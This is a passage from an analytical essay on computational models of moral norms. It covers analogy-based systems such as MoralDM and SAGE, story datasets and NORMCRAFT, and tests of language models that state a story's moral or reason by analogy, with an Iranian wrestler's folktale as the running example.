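For any dilemma, three of the other seven have the same causal structure and four have the opposite one. Those four include its own partner, which is usually the closest match on the surface. Blass and Forbus compared four search methods on each dilemma, using every non-empty subset of the other seven as the library (127 libraries per dilemma).

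| What the program searched | Correct with seven stored cases | Consistency checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| generalisations only, with MAC/FAC | 100% | fewest |
| single cases only, with MAC/FAC | 75% | more |
| generalisations and single cases, with MAC/FAC | 100% | most of the three MAC/FAC methods |
| every single case, with SME | 100% | one per stored case |

The consistency check described earlier rejects a match if it implies something that contradicts the program's stored facts. Searching only generalisations was as accurate as exhaustive comparison at every library size. It needed a second retrieval in 25 per cent of trials, compared with 35 per cent when searching single cases, and the number of consistency checks did not increase significantly as the library grew.

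The three MAC/FAC methods did about equally well with up to four stored cases. With five to seven, generalisations alone did significantly better than either of the others. Accuracy with single cases rose to almost 100 per cent at four stored cases, then fell to 75 per cent (six of eight trials) at seven. In the supplement, Blass and Forbus attribute the fall to their limit on retrieval. MAC/FAC returned at most three cases and could try only once more if the checks rejected them all. In a larger library, misleading cases could take up both attempts. Part of the advantage of generalisations therefore comes from this limit, since a program that kept retrieving single cases would eventually have found a good one.

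The limit also helps to interpret the improvement with library size. No method could succeed without at least one stored case of the right structure, and all of them usually succeeded with one. We calculate that a random library contains such a case 43 per cent of the time with one stored case, 71 per cent with two, 89 per cent with three, 97 per cent with four, and always with five or more. Most of the improvement in exhaustive comparison therefore probably reflects the greater chance of having a usable precedent, which merging made easier to find.

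### What the program already had

Each stored case included the right decision and a justification for it. For the bomb thrown onto the patio, the justification stated that throwing it would prevent a bad outcome, that the thrower would be responsible, and that the harm would not be the means of prevention. Blass and Forbus defend including these justifications by pointing out that parents tell children that an act is right and why.

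They also write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it. Nobody did write the principle down, but handwritten rules had already classified the harm in each new case as a means or a side effect, and the justifications used the same term. The rule "act unless the harm is the means" would presumably have solved all eight dilemmas. The experiment shows that a program can pick out a distinction from explained examples when its vocabulary already contains that distinction.

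Folktales often lack such explanations, so somebody has to write them. If one encoder says Pourya Vali was right because the young man was needy and another says it was because champions should be humble, SAGE may put the two versions into different generalisations, or merge them and weaken both reasons.

The consistency check also meant that the program could only answer correctly or give no answer in this experiment, so its scores don't measure how often it would give harmful advice if the rules missed the relevant fact. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary. They also had to edit the encodings slightly by hand, for example to state that a bus's passengers die when a trolley hits it.

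They planned to move on to cultural narratives such as Aesop's fables and to simulate how different stories lead to different decisions. No such study seems to have appeared. By 2016, Blass had begun writing his own stories about morally charged situations such as revenge. A Northwestern press release from June of that year, *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy* (Neuroscience News), still described models built from several cultures' stories as a future possibility. Blass then turned to law. His dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (2023), has chapters on court cases but none on fables.

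### Merging the plots of folktales

Mark Finlayson merged real folktales to find plots rather than norms. In *Deriving Narrative Morphologies via Analogical Story Merging* (2009), he set out to automate the analysis Vladimir Propp had used to work out his list of plot roles and the orders in which they may occur.

Story merging represents each tale as a separate chain of events, then merges similar events from different chains. It scores the result with Bayes' theorem, balancing the model's simplicity against how well it accounts for the tales. Finlayson (2010) selected sixteen of Propp's Russian tales in English translation, all with a single "move", or main plot sequence, because this made the order of events simpler. He planned to compare the extracted elements with Propp's own. Finlayson (2012) points out that readers can recognise villainy or revenge in a story that never uses those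 words.

Because story merging records the order of events, it could also preserve the difference between a deliberate act and an accident, which SAGE might lose. Pourya Vali hears the prayer before he loses. If he had heard it afterwards, his defeat would have helped someone only by accident. SAGE would distinguish the two versions only if the encoding stated the order or the cause.

A plot pattern describes what usually happens in a set of tales, not what people ought to do. Villainy is common in Propp's tales, for example, but readers wouldn't take it as recommended behaviour. To infer norms, a modeller would also need to know which events the tellers admire. Repeated versions of a tale would also bias the model towards the patterns they share, because it has to account for every copy.

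### Lessons from trespass cases

The later Northwestern work on law is a harder test of SAGE because its cases are much less alike than the eight dilemmas. *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset*, by Blass and Forbus, collects 88 cases with 112 claims of civil wrongs such as trespass and battery. In one trespass case, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's parking lot at night and dies when he hits a chain. In another, a man destroys a fence on his neighbour's land, and her father later dies. SME aligned the two cases by the wrong features, including the deaths and the plaintiffs' possessions.

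With a merging threshold of 0.1, SAGE merged only three of the 29 successful trespass claims. At 0.01, it produced five generalisations, none of which contained all the facts that make something a trespass. Across the three kinds of claim, SAGE's generalisations often included irrelevant details, such as people walking dogs or driving cars.

Blass and Forbus therefore replaced the similarity threshold with a prediction test. The program hides the conclusion of a new case, compares the case with a stored one, and merges them only if the comparison predicts the hidden conclusion. The new test produced nine generalisations about trespass, four of them complete. The change made little difference for assault and battery, where the encodings described the legally relevant events in more consistent terms.

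For folktales, the program could hide the hero's choice and merge two stories only if it can predict the choice in one from the other. The hidden part would have to include the judgment that the hero was right to lose, not just the fact that he lost. Otherwise, the program could merge the story of Pourya Vali with one about a wrestler who took a bribe to lose.

Blass and Forbus, in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, tested the generalisations on 100 claims. Turning the generalisations into if-then rules gave the best first answers, solving 47 claims. The rules solved 24 of the 29 claims in which nobody was liable, but only 23 of the 71 in which somebody was. Claims in which nobody is liable are easier because a program whose rules never apply will always output "nobody is liable".

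Direct analogy solved only 17 claims on the first attempt, and 11 of those solutions came from cases that had never merged with any other. A story library should therefore keep its outliers, such as Pourya Vali's tale when no other story closely resembles it. When Blass and Forbus let the program make up to six attempts and told it whether each was correct, it solved 46 claims. A program judging a new case would not get that feedback, but the result suggests that the program often had a useful precedent and did not choose it first.

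The legal collection also contains more successful claims than unsuccessful ones because, as Blass and Forbus explain, judges are more likely to publish an opinion when they find somebody liable. The three Iranian stories are even more one-sided. Every hero makes the sacrifice, so the stories don't show where the duty to sacrifice ends. Blass's 2016 proposal included near misses, which are stories that resemble the others but do not illustrate the same principle. For Pourya Vali's tale, the version in which the prize buys expensive clothes would be a good candidate, provided that people in the community agree that Ali should win it.

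## Using language models to find and apply a story's norm

Turning stories into logic is slow, and many of the faults described so far arise in that step. A language model can instead use the wrestler's story as people tell it. It can infer the norm behind Pourya Vali's choice by comparing what he did with what he could have done, state the story's moral in a sentence, or judge Ali's case with the story in its prompt as a precedent.

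Nobody seems to have tested all three uses on one community's own stories. The evidence comes from crowdworkers' anecdotes, lists of customs, plot summaries of novels and short tales written to illustrate proverbs.

### Learning from stories before large language models

In 2016, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using stories to teach values to an artificial agent that learns from rewards. Crowdworkers described the steps of an ordinary errand, such as picking up a prescription from a pharmacy. The system merged their accounts into a graph of events in their usual order and rewarded the agent for following it. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine might find that stealing it is quickest, but the reward from the stories makes waiting and paying the better choice.

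Such a graph reflects the crowdworkers' norms, and it records what people usually do, not what they admire. Since champions usually try to win, a graph built from ordinary accounts of wrestling would reward Pourya Vali for winning and treat his sacrifice as a mistake.

In 2020, Md Sultan Al Nahian, working with Riedl, Harrison and Spencer Frazier, trained classifiers to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour using *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly in the same situation, so the strip already labels good and bad conduct. The group also tested the classifiers on other fiction. They later used such a classifier to give agents in text-based games a second reward in addition to the one for completing the task. The classifier learns the manners that an American magazine teaches children,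 and it outputs only a label, so a user cannot see which norm or story it relied on.

### Seven sentences and two actions

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) puts the good and the bad action into the same story and adds the norm. It has 12,000 stories of seven sentences each. The table shows one, slightly shortened, beside an attempt to fit the wrestler's story into the same form.

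| Sentence | A story from the dataset | The wrestler's story |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash. | The strong should help the needy. |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks. | A champion is about to wrestle a poor young athlete. |
| Intention | He wants to tire her out. | ? |
| Moral action | He walks her on a leash for an hour. | He loses on purpose. |
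| Its consequence | She flops on the floor, exhausted. | The athlete can buy a house, and the champion's standing suffers. |
| Immoral action | He lets her off the leash. | He wins. |
| Its consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian. | He keeps his standing, and the mother's heart breaks. |

To infer a norm, a model receives everything except the norm and the consequences, and must produce the rule that separates the two actions. This works well for James, who can tire out his dog either way. But the form requires both actions to achieve the same intention, and no natural intention fits both of Pourya Vali's actions, since he can't keep his title by losing or help the athlete by winning. A dataset in this form will contain many stories about pursuing a goal decently and few about giving one up.

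Emelin and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to recognise the moral action. It was 79 to 84 per cent accurate when given only the action, 87 to 92 per cent when also given the norm, and 99 per cent when given the norm, the context and the consequence. They attribute the last figure to the crowdworkers' tendency to give good actions happy consequences, which let the model succeed by detecting whether the ending was pleasant. A model that relies on pleasant endings could easily misjudge Pourya Vali, who loses his reputation because of a good deed.

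The crowdworkers wrote each story around a norm from Social-Chem-101, an existing collection of everyday rules. In *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, Xi and Singh (2023) trace several such datasets, including this one, to norms extracted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who is to blame. The top-voted comment gives the verdict. Xi and Singh also cite a finding that the forum is more likely to condemn young and male posters.

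Emelin and colleagues left out controversial norms, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many norms on which communities differ. They might well have left out a norm that permits a champion to throw a match.

### NORMCRAFT

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model, the norm generator, to infer norms and gives its output to a second model, the responder, which answers the user. If somebody asks for advice on sunscreen, for example, the norm generator may add a local expectation about clothing, which the responder can work into its answer. The responder needs no training, so the same generator can serve many responders.

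The training data start from written statements of norms, not from stories. The statements come from a collection called PACT, which draws on two earlier ones, NormAd and CultureAtlas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each selected statement into one or more short scenarios, and the generator had to recover the norm from the scenario. Applied to the wrestler, the three kinds of scenario would be:

- *Prospective*: Pourya Vali has heard the mother's prayer but has not yet wrestled.
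- *Adherence*: he has lost on purpose.
- *Violation*: he has won.

The norm is the same in all three, so the generator cannot succeed by treating whatever a character does as customary. This corrects the main weakness of rewarding an agent for following the usual course of events.

The instructions to Claude required the norm's conditions to stay fixed. The generator therefore gets no training on cases where a norm seems to apply but doesn't, such as the version of Ali's dilemma in which the prize buys expensive clothes. A project that adapted the method to folktales would need a fourth kind of scenario to cover these cases.

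The final training set has 1,290 examples (340 prospective, 340 adherence and 610 violation) based on 610 norms. In 521 of the violation examples, the target also includes an explanation of how the behaviour conflicts with the norm. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on the full set in about 37 minutes on one graphics processor. The norms cover 124 countries and regions, an average of fewer than five each. They acknowledge that this breadth does not make the set representative of any one place.

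#### What the comparisons measured

They tested the system mainly on the 483 questions in SafeWorld, each with a cultural norm attached, and on 1,885 requests for advice from CultureBank, whose descriptions of customs come from TikTok and Reddit. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, listed the norms stated in each answer and compared them with the reference. *Coverage* is the percentage of answers that contain at least one matching norm. *Faithfulness* is the average share of an answer's norms that match. An answer that states four norms, one of which matches, counts fully towards coverage but scores 25 per cent for faithfulness.

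In the table, the responder is always Qwen3.5-4B. The last column shows accuracy on 2,315 multiple-choice questions from a social studies benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Responder fine-tuned on similar scenarios | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
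| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

NORMCRAFT did better than the fine-tuned responder on every measure except faithfulness on CultureBank. But it also uses an extra model, a generator more than twice the size of the responder, and much of the gain on SafeWorld came from adding that model rather than training it. The untrained generator raised coverage there by 20.3 points over the responder alone, compared with 24.4 points after training. Training mattered more for faithfulness, and for CultureBank, where the untrained generator reduced coverage.

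NORMCRAFT's advantage over showing the untrained generator three examples is also uncertain. Two people scored answers to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the three-example version 75 per cent for coverage and NORMCRAFT 73 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. But they confirmed that NORMCRAFT was better than the responder alone, which scored 51 per cent.

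The same trained generator improved both SafeWorld measures for all 14 responders tested, raising coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points. The smallest models tended to gain the most. On the multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy for ten of 11 responders and slightly lowered it for the largest, which had scored 99.3 per cent without the generator.

Larger commercial models can supply norms without this training. When Claude Opus 5.5 generated the norms, coverage on SafeWorld was 84.3 per cent, compared with 76.8 for NORMCRAFT, but faithfulness was lower, at 49.4 per cent compared with 53.2. A small trained generator therefore makes most sense for projects that cannot afford a large model or do not want to send a community's material to a company.

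The closest thing to a test on stories used 1,000 items from *Moral Stories*. The generator received the situation, the intention and both actions, and had to infer the norm. Training raised its score from the automated judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.798 to 0.831, but giving the untrained generator three examples in its prompt raised it more, to 0.852.

#### Where its norms come from

The same family of models wrote and checked the scenarios, so a cultural assumption those models share could go unnoticed at every stage. Some errors did remain in the 521 examples with explanations, where the instruction allows no more than one statement but the target contains two or three.

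The measures reward agreement with a reference, so they may not credit a genuine practice that the reference omits. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the system cannot express confidence or settle a conflict between norms. They add that it may present a country as culturally uniform or a common practice as an obligation. In Ali's case, a generator that listed both helping the needy and competing honestly would leave the responder to decide between them.

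### Stating the moral

Asking a model for a story's moral takes a single prompt. *Lessons Without Borders* (Wu and Piper, 2026) cites earlier studies, including Hobson et al. (2024), in which models produced plausible morals for stories in widely used languages such as English and Chinese.

Some datasets treat one moral per story as correct. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022) collected Chinese and English stories and tested whether models could connect plots with their morals. *MORABLES* (2025) has 709 short stories and fables, mostly from the Western literary tradition, each with a moral attributed to its author or translator. Having a single correct moral suits a fable with a printed lesson better than the wrestler's story, which can teach either generosity or modesty.

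Wu and Piper therefore compared the range of morals that people and models produce. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different languages, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, which gave 588 morals. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. They prompted each model to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

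To compare two morals, Wu and Piper converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to a typical person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less from one language to another than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals included the idea of justice. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o wrote about self-sacrifice in both Hungarian and Japanese, while a German reader and a Dutch reader both took the lesson to be about fate.

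The measured cultural difference among people was small. Two morals in the same language were 0.011 more similar than two in different languages, against a baseline of 0.42, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The results show more clearly that people in the same place differ from one another, and that the models reproduce the centre of that variation but not its full range. Wu and Piper had discarded about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked model-written, which could have exaggerated the contrast between people and models, but restoring them did not change the conclusions.

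In a separate survey, readers from the same countries preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote to those written by people, including people from their own country. This is another reason to ask community members for a story's moral before showing them a model's draft.

The sameness may extend to stories that models write themselves. In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues (2025) collected 456 stories that people had written about 59 morally charged photographs and had GPT-4o write another 456. For a picture of voting, one person wrote about Frank, who hurries to vote for the board of his local moose lodge and finds three other ballots, probably the board members' own. GPT-4o wrote about a town gathering on Election Day, where a widower votes with his late wife's hopes for unity in mind.

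The moral vocabulary in the human stories was spread fairly evenly over care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, while in GPT-4o's stories it was concentrated on care. This focus on care persisted even when the prompt gave the model an imaginary profile with care at zero and one of the other values at its maximum. The study covers only one model and one language, English, and counting moral words can miss a moral conveyed through the plot. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with pipelines like NORMCRAFT, in which a model writes the practice scenarios.

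One partial remedy is to name the readers in the prompt. *Social Story Frames* (2025) has a template for the moral that many readers in a particular Reddit community would draw from a story. A collector could likewise ask a model which moral retired teachers in Tabriz would draw, and then which moral young wrestlers would. But Wu and Piper's prompts also named a nationality, and the models still gave similar answers, so the output is at best a list of candidate morals to check with real teachers and wrestlers.

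### Judging a case from a retrieved story

A model can also use a story as a precedent without first reducing it to a moral. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for each story in the library.
2. Compute one for the new case, and retrieve the few stories closest to it.
3. Put those stories and the case into a prompt.
4. Ask what the person should do, which story supports the answer, and where the story and the case differ.

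No study seems to have tried this with a community's moral stories. The closest evidence is a comparison in NORMCRAFT, where the program retrieved three written norms from the training data and gave them to the responder. On CultureBank, coverage fell from 81.3 per cent to 50.1 per cent with embeddings and 45.3 per cent with keyword search. There were so few norms per country that the search must often have returned irrelevant ones. The result shows that giving the responder a poor precedent can be worse than giving it none, but it is not a fair test of retrieval from a good library.

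Retrieval by embedding is likely to favour surface similarity, as the first stage of MAC/FAC does. If it does put Pourya Vali's story in the prompt, the result depends on whether the model compares the story with Ali's case by its relations or by surface details such as wrestlers and mosques.

### Do models match stories by structure or by surface?

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) frames the issue as whether models have internalised the structures of storytelling or only exploit surface correlations. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, built a test that separates the two. Each of its roughly 1,100 items has a base story and two candidate stories, one of which illustrates the same proverb as the base. In the hardest items, the correct candidate looks nothing like the base, while the wrong one looks very similar. In one, the base is about hard work that earns a reward.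 The correct candidate is about a couple who get through a difficult time, and the wrong one is set at work but ends in rejection.

The variants of the wrestler story make a similar test item. Pourya Vali's match is the base story, Ali's table-tennis match for a marriage is the better analogy, and the wrestling match for expensive clothes is the tempting wrong answer.

Sourati and colleagues found that models mostly recognised analogies between stories that were similar on the surface. When the stories differed on the surface, even GPT-4 did worse than chance unless the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. With worked examples, the best model scored only halfway between chance and human performance.

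Those results are three years old and are weak evidence about today's strongest models, for which no results on this benchmark seem to have appeared. A follow-up, *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that their answers depended heavily on the instructions. Qwen got 88 per cent of the analogies with a similar surface right when it had to work out each story's message, but only 52 per cent when it had to match the events of the same stories.

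Khojasteh and colleagues also question what the benchmark measures. Two stories can share a proverb even though opposite things happen in them, as when one parent has faithful children and another has unfaithful ones. That is a fair objection to calling the task structural analogy, but such pairs are useful for a library of norms. For example, a tale about a champion who crushes a needy opponent and lives in disgrace would teach the same lesson as Pourya Vali's, and a matcher that requires the same events in the same relations could miss the connection.

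### The wrestler's variants, two ways

No published experiment has tested a language model and MoralDM on the same variants of Ali's dilemma, so the differences below are inferred from what is known about each.

| | Formal matching | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | slow encoding, then cheap comparisons | little preparation, then a charge for every judgement |
| Coverage | only encoded stories, with no answer below the threshold | any story in prose, usually with an answer |
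| Explanation | a list of matched statements | reasons in prose, which may not be what produced the answer |
| Wording | depends on the encoder's choice of relations | depends on the prompt and the format of the story |
| Famous tales | uses only the encoded version | may add details from training data |
| Default norms | those the modeller wrote into the rules | those most common in the training data, much of it in English |

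A language model's greatest advantage is the range of stories it can handle. It can process the wrestler's tale as a storyteller tells it, including the mention of a broken heart, which EA NLU represented as an event of breaking. It also makes a library of thousands of stories practical. But when the library contains nothing relevant, MoralDM's analogical module returns no answer, while a language model will probably fall back on general moral norms and may still cite whichever story it was given.

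The two kinds of explanation have to be checked differently. When SME gives the clothes version a lower score, anyone can see that `causes` and `benefits` no longer match. When a language model writes that Ali need not lose because expensive clothes are a luxury, that may justify the verdict without having caused it. The modeller has to test the explanation by changing one detail at a time. If the verdict stays the same when the clothes become medicine for the mother, it did not depend on the clothes being a luxury.

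Both methods are sensitive to wording. In the shortened encodings of the wrestler's story, replacing `benefits` with `buys` and `marries` reversed the ranking of the marriage and clothes versions. With a language model, changing the question carries an equivalent risk, as with Qwen's fall from 88 to 52 per cent. A modeller can at least repeat the question in several forms, with little extra work, and report how often the verdict changes.

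Prior exposure to the test material is a problem only for the language model. Dehghani's retellings and results have been public since 2009, so a model's training data may include both the dilemma and the Iranian students' answers. If so, agreement with those answers would be little evidence that the model had applied the story's norm. Newly collected stories make safer tests, as do versions of the existing ones with altered names, sports and stakes.

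The test must also separate the story's influence from the model's own view. As in the Iranian experiments, a request for clothes may simply seem less deserving, but a modeller can easily control for this by running each variant with no story, with the wrestler's story, and with an unrelated tale of sacrifice. Only a change that appears with the wrestler's story, and mainly in the marriage version, would show that the model used the story as a precedent. If the model recommends winning in every condition, as nearly all the American students did, its default norms have probably overridden the story library.

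### Letting a formal matcher check the model

Khojasteh and colleagues built YARN, a hybrid meant to combine the language model's coverage with the matcher's strictness. A language model splits each story into short phrases, one for each event, and replaces them with more general descriptions. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload". Each event also gets labels for whether it is a state, an action or an outcome, whether it is good or bad for the main character, and where it falls in the plot. The mapper then pairs the events of two stories one to one, scoring pairs by the similarity of their embeddings.

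The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-8B. The first column of results is for a different test, with very short stories and four choices.

| Method | Very short stories | ARN, similar surface | ARN, different surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone, direct answer | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| Model alone, step by step | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| Mapper with the original event phrases | 17 | 67 | 24 |
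| Mapper with general descriptions | 41 | 67 | 46 |
| Mapper with descriptions and good-or-bad labels | 46 | 63 | 47 |

When the stories' surface details differed, the mapper did much better with general descriptions, but it still scored below chance. One setting beat chance in every category of ARN. There, the model summed up each story in a single phrase, which left no separate events to align, so the comparison was in effect between two morals.

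Some of the errors would be serious in a moral library. The model sometimes added events, such as a husband deciding to stay with his wife when the story says only that he appreciates her. The embeddings for "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" were similar because the words overlap. YARN's labels could also misrepresent the wrestler Pourya Vali's defeat as a plain loss, because they describe what is good or bad for the main character. Khojasteh and colleagues note that YARN has no layer for morality and suggest adding one.

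A stricter hybrid would keep SME as the matcher and have the language model write the statements from a fixed vocabulary, citing the sentence that supports each one. The model would also propose a precedent and a verdict, for example that Ali should lose in the clothes version because Pourya Vali did. The matcher would check for the relations that made the wrestler's loss admirable, find that the prize goes to the mother, not to the opponent, and return the proposal with the unmatched statement, `benefits(prize, athlete)`. It would need a rule that a precedent counts only if the reason for the original choice also matches, because SME alone would still carry over the inference that Ali loses.

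The check is reliable only if the statements are accurate. If the model writes that the clothes benefit the opponent because his mother's happiness benefits him, the match succeeds and the check accepts the faulty precedent. Comparing the model's encodings of the marriage and clothes versions could expose this error, but a person should still read the few statements on which the verdict depends.

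## Checking the model against people's judgements

However a program reaches its verdicts, researchers can check them only by putting the same cases to people in the community. They can then compare the majority choice, the spread of answers, and the shift in answers when the story changes. In the version of Ali's dilemma where the prize would pay for a marriage, 83 per cent of the Iranian students wanted him to lose. In the wrestling version where it would buy expensive clothes, 65 per cent did. The majority choice was the same in both versions, but the spread went from 83–17 to 65–35, a shift of 18 percentage points.

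A program can get one of these right and miss the others. The first three programs in this table are invented, and the last is MoralDM. MoralDM gives a single answer to each case, so it in effect predicts that either everybody or nobody will want Ali to lose.

| Program | Predicted support for losing (marriage, clothes) | Majority | Spread | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends losing | 100%, 100% | right twice | off by 17 and 35 points | none |
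| Ignores what the prize is for | 74%, 74% | right twice | off by 9 and 9 | none |
| Underestimates support for losing | 60%, 42% | right once | off by 23 and 23 | exactly right |
| MoralDM | 100%, 0% | right once | off by 17 and 65 | right direction, far too large |

The shift is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a program uses the stories at all, because a program that always prefers sacrifice can match a majority but cannot change its answer between versions.

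### The simulation of the Iranian results

Dehghani added the three Iranian stories to MoralDM's library and ran the program on the variants. In the surface variants, it chose sacrifice because the intention it carried over from the story still had moral value. In variants with a structural change, it rejected the analogy and used its rules instead, choosing whatever benefited the main character most. To represent the Americans, he then removed the stories, and the program chose self-interest every time.

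He reports these outputs by type of variant, not case by case. He never mentions the combined variants, and about the value variants he makes only the general remark that a different protected value can invalidate the analogy. Both types presumably led to self-interest, so the table marks those outputs as implied.

| Story and variant | Iranians choosing sacrifice (%) | MoralDM with the stories | Same as the majority? |
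|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, surface | 83 | sacrifice | yes |
| Wrestler, structure | 65 | self-interest | no |
| Wrestler, combined | 82 | self-interest (implied) | no |
| Wrestler, value | 68 | self-interest (implied) | no |
| Boy soldier, surface | 50 | sacrifice | students evenly divided |
| Boy soldier, structure | 32 | self-interest | yes |
| Boy soldier, combined | 45 | self-interest (implied) | yes |
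| Boy soldier, value | 30 | self-interest (implied) | yes |
| Farmer, surface | 83 | sacrifice | yes |
| Farmer, structure | 56 | self-interest | no |
| Farmer, combined | 47 | self-interest (implied) | yes |

Of the six stated outputs, three match the majority and two do not. With the implied outputs included, MoralDM has six matches, four misses and a tie, the same score that a program would get by always recommending sacrifice.

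Dehghani had judged the program on the psychologists' dilemmas by the majority's answer. Here he concluded that it matched the students because it distinguished between the variants. MoralDM does better when judged on the shift in answers between variants. From the surface to the structure variant, Iranian support for sacrifice fell by 18 points for the wrestler, 18 for the boy soldier and 27 for the farmer, and the program's answer changed in the same direction each time. But the structural change never turned a clear Iranian majority for sacrifice into a majority against it. The implied outputs for the combined variants also match the students poorly in the wrestler's case, where support fell by only one point.

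The program's change of answer depends heavily on its fallback rule. When MoralDM rejects the analogy with Pourya Vali, this means only that his story does not settle Ali's case. The recommendation to win comes from a separate rule that favours Ali's own interests. A student who thinks the story doesn't apply may still feel that a champion can spare a prize. If the fallback rule had favoured the needier person, the program would probably have recommended losing in both the marriage and the clothes cases, and its answer would not have changed.

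The boy soldier's case has problems of its own. Dehghani explains how the structural change spoils the intention in the other two stories, where the wrestler would be paying for a luxury and the farmer would be seeking fame. He gives no such explanation for the boy, who means to stop the enemy in both versions. Also, if the students read the Persian texts he printed, they were not judging quite the same cases as the program.

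Without the stories, MoralDM matches the American majority in all eleven variants, because most Americans chose self-interest in each one. But it could not have answered differently, since the only rule it could still apply favours the main character. Comparing only majorities also hides how divided the Americans were about the farmer, with 46 per cent choosing sacrifice in the surface variant and 48 per cent in the combined variant. In the wrestler's case, MoralDM may have reached the majority's answer for a different reason. Dehghani suggests that the Americans wanted to respect the rules of the game, while MoralDM recommends winning because Ali gains by it.

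### Can the program reproduce disagreement?

MoralDM could predict a spread of answers if researchers ran it once for each respondent, with a library containing only the stories that person knows. The students' own reports allow a rough estimate. In the wrestler's surface variant, 66 per cent named Pourya Vali. If the program had his story for those students and no story for the rest, it would predict 66 per cent support for losing, whereas the actual figure was 83 per cent.

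The same calculation gives 88 per cent for the farmer, close to the actual 83, but 93 per cent for the boy soldier, although only half of the students wanted him to die. Nearly everybody knew that story, but many did not follow it. For the structure variants, the program would predict no support, whatever the respondents remembered, because it rejects the analogy for everyone. Actual support was 65, 32 and 56 per cent.

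Different memories therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Respondents may also draw different morals from the same story, or set different limits on how much a person should give up. A modeller could represent the different morals by giving each simulated respondent one that tellers supplied, such as generosity or modesty, in the same proportions as among the tellers. Modelling the limits would require data that the Iranian studies did not collect, such as answers to a series of dilemmas in which the sacrifice gradually increases.

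### Four dilemmas and an added rule

Before he turned to stories, Dehghani tried to model Iranian judgements with rules alone. He gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran (143 men and 127 women), all university students or pupils preparing for college. One was the famine dilemma, and the others were about saving some species of fish by letting others die out, giving up an old-growth forest for a larger one, and moving financial support from one factory to another with more workers.

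He first asked whether people held the thing at stake as a protected value, then looked at what those people chose.

| Dilemma | Held it as a protected value (%) | Choice of most who did |
|---|---|---|
| Famine (human life) | 67 | divert the convoy (79%) |
| Fish species | 42 | act (81%) |
| Forest | 29 | do nothing (89%) |
| Factory jobs | 23 | do nothing (85%) |

The answers about the forest and the factory fit Ritov and Baron's finding that people refuse to violate a protected value, but the answers about the famine and the fish strongly contradict it. Dehghani treated the respondents' explanation, that a smaller group may be sacrificed for a larger one, as a distinct way of reasoning and wrote a rule for it. Under this rule, MoralDM picks the sacrifice when a choice violates a protected value for a greater good and the culture regards such a sacrifice as moral. With the rule, MoralDM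 matched the Iranian participants in all four cases.

This fit is weak evidence because the rule could hardly have failed. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 16 patterns, and someone who has already seen the answers can write rules to reproduce any of them. The new rule also probably changed only one answer. In Dehghani's printed facts, only human life counts as protected, so the program would already have compared outcomes in the other three dilemmas, as he says most participants did. In the famine dilemma, the new rule selects the option that saves more people. The program therefore picks the better outcome in all four dilemmas, and a much simpler program that ignored protected values would do the same. Yet MoralDM's designers had built it because comparing outcomes failed to predict people's choices in the original experiments.

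Modelling only the people who held each value as protected would be a harder test, because these people acted in two dilemmas and refused to act in the other two. The printed facts would not be enough to pass it, since they describe sacrifice as moral only where people are concerned. A program that treated the fish as protected would therefore not sacrifice any, although 81 per cent chose to. The modeller would have to add a fact about fish, so the program would again succeed only after a repair.

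Another difficulty is that the word "sacrifice" covers two different acts. Pourya Vali gives up his own standing, whereas the 100 people in the first refugee camp don't volunteer, and whoever diverts the convoy sacrifices them. Dehghani connects the famine answers to the prominence of sacrifice in Iranian culture, but someone can admire Pourya Vali and still refuse to divert the convoy. New respondents could judge pairs of dilemmas, one in which the person deciding bears the loss and one in which strangers do. If a single idea of sacrifice underlies both judgements, people who favour self-sacrifice should be more likely to favour sacrificing strangers.

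The new sacrifice rule also needs testing together with the stories. Dehghani does not mention it when describing the simulation of the three tales. If the rule had been active, the model might well have selected the boy soldier's death in every version, with or without a stored story, because one death would save many people. A single model of these students' norms should pass both tests with the same rules active.

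### Does intention decide moral worth?

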